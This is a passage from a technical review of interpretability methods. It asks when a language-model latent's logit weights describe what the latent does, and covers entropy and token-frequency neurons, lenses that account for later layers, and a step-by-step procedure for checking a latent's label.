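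Paulo and colleagues found that the scores of input-centric descriptions were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant after that. If these descriptions worked poorly for late latents, their scores should have fallen towards the end of the model. This is the most direct evidence against the claim that activating texts of late latents have little in common, at least for the average latent. The result may partly be due to an easy test, since they say that the choice of non-activating examples needs refinement. If those examples are unrelated to the activating ones, even a vague description can separate the two. The average could also hide a group of output latents with low scores, such as the one for reputation.

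A more basic objection is that the model computes every latent's activation from the text, so any pattern in the tokens that follow is also a fact about the input. If a latent promotes "hair" wherever "hair" is likely, then "text in which the next word is probably 'hair'" is a correct input-centric description and just as short as the output-centric one. Paulo and colleagues accept this for their own example, the reputation latent, which fires where the likely next words relate to reputation.

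Most example passages include the word after the activating token, so an explainer could often find such a description by looking there. Input-centric descriptions may therefore fall short partly because explainers look for a shared topic and ignore the next word. But a description based on the next word would fit a latent that suppresses "hair" just as well as one that promotes it.

The scores in the table above also support using activating text. Combinations that included it did best on every evaluation of Gemma-2-2B. Adding it to the two output-centric methods raised the input score from 53.1% to 66.6% in the residual stream and from 24.3% to 55.7% in the MLP dictionaries.

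On the output side, activating text helped less and less consistently. In the residual stream, adding it to TokenChange raised the output score from 54.9% to 61.9%, but adding it to VocabProj lowered the score from 56.5% to 52.0%. VocabProj and TokenChange together scored 63.0% without activating text, and adding it raised that score by only 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error.

The format of a description also affects its score, which makes the combinations harder to interpret. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that long descriptions do well on the input side because they give the sentence writer more words to include, any of which might activate the latent. Combinations also aren't always better at describing effects. In the MLP neurons of an instruction-tuned Llama model, which have no sparse dictionary, VocabProj alone had the best output score, 45.8%.

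### The best description may still be incomplete

For output latents in the last few layers, there is a good argument that logit effects tell us more about what a latent does than any other single description. The tests mostly agree, although none of them isolates those latents. Logit effects are not always enough, however, because activating text can add information, as it does for the "war" latent.

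Logit weights don't show when a latent fires. A dictionary could contain two latents with the same decoder vector, both promoting "war", where one fires in business news and the other in military history. Their logit weights would be identical, and amplifying either would make the model more likely to write "war". But removing the first would affect sentences about trade disputes and not sentences about battles, and we could only know which latent to remove by looking at the text that activates each one.

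## When does a logit description mislead?

Logit weights can also give the wrong idea of what a latent does when it fires. The most extreme case is a unit that changes the whole next-token distribution even though its logit weights are all close to zero.

### Writing where the unembedding doesn't read

Gurnee and colleagues found such a unit among the GPT-2 medium neurons with the largest weights. It was in the last layer, and its logit weights varied less across the vocabulary than those of any other neuron in the model. This was odd because training penalises large weights, so a neuron that still has them should be doing something useful. They called it an entropy neuron because fixing its activation at higher values raised the entropy of the prediction, while the correct token mostly kept its rank.

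Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these neurons act. Suppose the neuron adds $a\,n$ to the final residual stream, where $a$ is its activation, and call the rest of the stream $r$. The vector $n$ is long but points in a direction that the unembedding ignores, so $W_U n \approx 0$. The logits are then

$$\ell = \frac{1}{s}\,W_U\,(r + a\,n) \approx \frac{1}{s}\,W_U\,r$$

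The neuron's own term has vanished, but $s$, the scale of the final normalisation, still depends on the whole vector. If $n$ is at right angles to $r$ and the stream has $D$ entries, then with RMSNorm

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert r\rVert^2 + a^2\lVert n\rVert^2}{D}}$$

As the neuron writes more, $s$ grows, and the normalisation shrinks every difference between logits by the same factor. For example, if $a\,n$ is three quarters as long as $r$, then $s$ grows by a factor of 1.25. Three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0 would end up with 3.2, 1.6 and 0, and their probabilities would go from 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 to 0.80, 0.16 and 0.03. The order stays the same, but the model is less confident. A neuron can also make the model more confident by cancelling part of the stream that already lies along $n$, which would explain why Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with this opposite effect.

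An unembedding has many more outputs than inputs, so it's surprising that some directions in the residual stream barely affect the logits. Stolfo and colleagues checked for such directions with a singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much a vector of fixed length changes the logits. In GPT-2 small, the singular values drop to nearly zero for roughly the last dozen of the 768 directions, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those.

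They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, both normally and with $s$ frozen at its original value. Freezing $s$ made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in the last layer, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

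One of these neurons in GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss where the model is right, but prevents very large losses where the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active on repeated text, where the model can copy what came next the first time. When Stolfo and colleagues repeated a 100-token passage and held the neuron at its average activation from the first occurrence, the entropy during the second occurrence fell by up to 70%.

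*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirms the pattern in GPT-2 medium, where removing the three strongest such neurons changed the entropy far more than the loss. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found nearly the same neurons in Llama and Mistral models before and after post-training, so they seem to persist through further training.

### Latents of this kind

Sun and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in the last-layer dictionary of Gemma 2 2B. They measured how much of each latent's encoder vector lies in the ten directions that the unembedding weights least. Only about 65 latents (0.4%) had a share above 0.2, but three quarters of them were dense. Those dense ones made up 40% of all dense latents at that layer and were twice as numerous as the alphabet latents.

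For some latents, the tokens with the highest logit weights did not help explain the latent. They were mostly tokens that hardly ever occur in training data. Every latent has ten highest-weighted tokens, even if all its logit weights are close to zero, and ranked lists, skew and kurtosis don't measure the overall size of the weights.

Some of these latents regulate confidence. Removing one opposite pair lowered the entropy of the model's predictions much more than removing random latents did, and the effect shrank when Sun and colleagues froze the normalisation scale. The pair's activation also closely followed the entropy of the output. Other latents in the group had almost no effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues suggest they may track something else, such as how strongly many heads attend to the first token by default. Selecting latents by encoder vector may also have included some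 that read from these directions but write little to them.

### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons whose logit weights are far from zero but follow a pattern that a list of top tokens would hide. A token-frequency neuron raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. If $f_v$ is the frequency of token $v$, adding $c \ln f_v$ to every logit gives

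$$p'_v \propto p_v\, f_v^{\,c}$$

If one token is 1,000 times as common as another, a neuron with $c = 0.1$ doubles its odds relative to the rarer one. The top of the list would contain words such as "the" and "and", so a reader might conclude that the neuron promotes function words. With a negative $c$, the top of the list would contain obscure fragments and look like noise. In either case, plotting all the logit weights against log frequency would reveal the pattern.

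When the context gives no information about the next token, a model's best prediction is the frequency distribution of tokens, so neurons that move the prediction towards that distribution can regulate confidence. Stolfo and colleagues found one in Pythia-410M that does this when its activation rises, by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Their explanation is that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. A reader who correctly sees from the logit weights that the neuron suppresses common tokens could therefore wrongly conclude that it moves the prediction away from the frequency distribution.

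Sun and colleagues' taxonomy has no class for token-frequency latents, but they explained fewer than half of the dense latents, so some of the rest could be token-frequency latents.

### What later layers do to a direct effect

If one block remains after a latent, that block adds $W_U A d$ to the latent's direct effect $W_U d$, where $A$ is the block's response to small changes in its input. If $A d$ is $-0.5\,d$, the block cancels half of the direct effect, and if it is $+d$, the block doubles it. If $A d$ is long and points in a different direction from $d$, most of the effect falls on tokens with small logit weights.

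*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) gives an example of this last case. An MLP's output reaches the logits mainly through an attention head in the next layer, which multiplies it by the head's matrix $W_{OV}$. The correct reading of an output vector $w$ is then $W_U W_{OV} w$, while the usual $W_U w$ captures only a side effect. The paper calls such readings "illusory" and criticises studies that justify them only by how plausible the tokens look. Other components mainly change where a later head attends, and a list of promoted tokens can't show this. Liu and Deng measure this kind of influence separately, by how far a latent's decoder vector shifts each head's queries and keys.

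The whole-layer comparison by McGrath and colleagues and the description scores of Gur-Arieh and colleagues both suggest that logit weights become more reliable with depth, but neither shows how many remaining layers it takes to make them unreliable. No one seems to have published a curve comparing the direct and total effects of latents by number of remaining layers.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, offer the most detailed look at a single depth. They removed the same latent in many different texts, at a point in Gemma-2-2B with 13 layers still to run, and recorded the change $\Delta^{(i)}$ in the logits each time. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of texts:

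$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \cos\big(\Delta^{(i)}, \Delta^{(k)}\big)$$

If only the direct effect mattered and the normalisation scale stayed fixed, every $\Delta^{(i)}$ would be a negative multiple of $W_U d$, and $C$ would be exactly 1. In practice, few latents in any of the three kinds of dictionary tested had effects that pointed consistently in one direction. Latents involved in recalling which country a city is in had fairly orderly effects, but these usually spread over several directions. Latents involved in copying or in following a rule from the prompt mostly had scattered effects.

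The latents with scattered effects still mattered to the model's performance. In one task, the model had to find trigger words in a prompt and give the label that earlier examples had paired with them. Removing nine latents together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine comparable latents left it at 93.6%. A latent that helps with copying promotes whichever token should be copied, so it has no fixed set of tokens to list. Hoang and colleagues picked these latents because they were active on nearly all prompts of a task, whatever the answer, so scattered effects were to be expected. The results also don't cover the last few layers, where effects have much less room to vary.

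### Lenses that include later layers

Several methods try to correct logit weights for what later layers do. For a latent at layer $\ell$ with decoder vector $d$, they compare as follows:

| Method | What it computes | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Logit weights | $W_U\,d$ | Direct effect only |
| Tuned lens | $W_U A_\ell\,d$, with $A_\ell$ trained to predict the final output | Changes of coordinates between layers |
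| Jacobian lens | $W_U J_\ell\,d$, with $J_\ell$ averaged over many texts | Average effect of a small change |
| TokenChange | Change in the logits when the latent is set high | Average effect of a large change |
| Ablation | Change in the logits when the latent is removed | Effect in one text |

As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises, hidden states drift as they pass through the layers, so an early layer's coordinates may not match those of the unembedding. The logit lens is then biased towards certain tokens, and on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, it fails completely. The tuned lens addresses this by learning a linear map (plus a constant) for each layer that translates hidden states into the final layer's coordinates. But the map is trained to predict the model's output, so it can pick up correlations. If a direction is usually present when the model is about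 to write "war", the tuned lens may translate it as "war" even if removing the direction would change nothing.

The Jacobian lens, introduced in the 2026 Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoids this by measuring how the residual stream at layer $\ell$ influences the final residual stream. It averages the Jacobian between the two over 1,000 prompts. The logit lens is the special case in which this matrix is the identity. The Jacobian lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. In the last few layers they switch to the predicted next token, which supports using plain logit weights there.

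An average over texts still can't describe an effect that changes from text to text, and it depends on which texts are included. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that, in Ministral-3-8B, Jacobian lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text gave different top tokens for the same hidden states on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1% to 10% of prompts.

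TokenChange also averages over texts, and it may set the latent higher than it ever goes by itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues left it out of their manual comparison because its descriptions were often similar to those from logit weights. That suggests the correction makes little difference for many latents, though they didn't measure how many. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the plain logit lens strongly predicts where steering works, despite the mismatch in coordinates. For a latent in the last few layers, ablating it on a handful of texts is probably a better use of time than fitting a lens.

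### What a short list leaves out

Labelling pipelines usually give the labelling model only the two ends of the ranking. The pipeline in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), for example, provides the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed tokens. Twenty tokens can't show that a latent raises every word with a leading space, or that its weights follow token frequency. The pipeline also gives the model the latent's layer and the hint that deep layers tend to contain output latents. This may well improve the labels, but it means they can't be used as evidence that output latents are common in deep layers.

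A longer list doesn't help when no token names what the latent represents. Gur-Arieh and colleagues mention position in the text as an example, and Sun and colleagues found latents that track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a simpler example, the long word "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several tokens, none of which means the whole word.

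Sun and colleagues also found pairs of latents in the middle layers whose meaning seems to depend on the text, so no fixed list of tokens would describe them. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference in another. When they steered the model with the best such pairs, a judge could usually tell which latent they had used by comparing the output with examples from the same passage. The judge found 53% to 80% of cases unclear with examples from other passages, compared with 2% to 5% with examples from the same passage.

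### Reading logits in shared features

Token lists are also an awkward unit because each token has only one row in the unembedding. The row for "bug" serves both insects and software, while "London" and its Chinese translation have separate rows despite meaning the same thing. *Sparse Readout Prism* deals with this by training a sparse autoencoder on the rows themselves. Each row $w_v$ becomes

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i c_{v,i}\, g_i + e_v$$

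where $\mu$ is the average row, the $g_i$ are directions that many tokens share, and $e_v$ is what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Taking the dot product with a hidden state $h$ splits a token's score into contributions from these directions:

$$h \cdot w_v = h \cdot \mu + \sum_i c_{v,i}\,(h \cdot g_i) + h \cdot e_v$$

The first term is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens put "bug" 20.37 above "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B. The shared directions contributed 20.43 to this difference and the remainder contributed −0.06. The largest contributions came from directions related to software defects.

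Across six models, the method got both the sign of such differences right and their size to within 50% in 72% to 81% of cases, which was 9 to 17 percentage points better than the best of six simpler methods. With eight directions per sense, the contributions also identified the intended sense of an ambiguous word in new sentences with 90% accuracy in Qwen3.5-2B. Accuracy was 41% when the training labels were shuffled and 96% for a classifier that used the whole hidden state.

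However, the explanations are long. Covering 80% of the contributions to a score typically took between 65 and 107 directions, depending on the model. Reconstructing the rows well also doesn't guarantee good predictions. In one Gemma 4 model, the rebuilt unembedding captured most of the variation in the rows but agreed with the original on the top token only 33% of the time.

The main experiments apply the method to hidden states $h$, but the same algebra works for a latent's decoder vector. Some of the shared directions involve capital letters, spacing and punctuation, so a partition latent might show up as one large contribution instead of a puzzling list of tokens. The method wouldn't fix any of the problems with later layers, since it only changes how we read the direct effect.

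### Tokens further ahead

A latent can also affect words that the model writes later, because attention heads at the next position can use the latent's output. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a latent as planning for a future word if that word is among the latent's top tokens by logit weight and if suppressing the latent changes what the model writes before reaching the word. The top tokens may therefore include a word that the model will write later rather than next. Someone who checked only the next token would conclude that the latent has little effect.

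Late latents can affect later tokens through attention only to a limited extent, because this requires an attention block after the latent. A latent in the residual stream after the last layer has no such block, so it can affect later tokens only by changing which token the model writes now. A latent a few layers earlier has only a few attention blocks after it that could carry its effect to later positions.

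Results from the Jacobian lens are consistent with this. When a prompt asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to introspect while counting to five, the lens's readings in the middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last few layers, the readings shifted to the next token. But this is one example, and no study seems to have measured how often late latents affect later tokens. Gao and colleagues included later positions in their ablations but combined all 16 positions into one number.

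### Checking a label

Suppose the logit weights of a late latent suggest the label "promotes years". These steps would test it:

1. Plot all the logit weights, not just the top ten. Compare their spread, relative to the length of the decoder vector, with that of other latents in the layer. If it is unusually small, the latent may act through the normalisation.
2. Plot the weights against log token frequency, and separately for tokens with and without a leading space or a capital letter. A clear pattern in either plot makes "years" too narrow a label.
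3. Collect texts where the latent fires at various strengths, including some where a year is a plausible next token. In a model with tied embeddings, leave out texts where the current token is itself a year.
4. Remove the latent from each text and plot the change in every logit against the predicted change, $-\frac{z}{s}W_U d$, after subtracting the median from both. A slope near 1 means that the direct effect is nearly the whole effect. A lower slope means that later layers cancel part of it, and a higher one means that they amplify it. If tokens far from the line changed a lot, the label should include them.
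5. Repeat the removal with the normalisation scale frozen. If the entropy changes much less than before, the latent also regulates confidence.
6. Remove the latent at one position, keep the following text the same, and check whether the logits of years change at later positions.

If the slope varies widely between texts, a single list of tokens is not an adequate label, and the description should include the kind of text where each effect occurs. Even a label that passes every step applies only to one latent in one dictionary.
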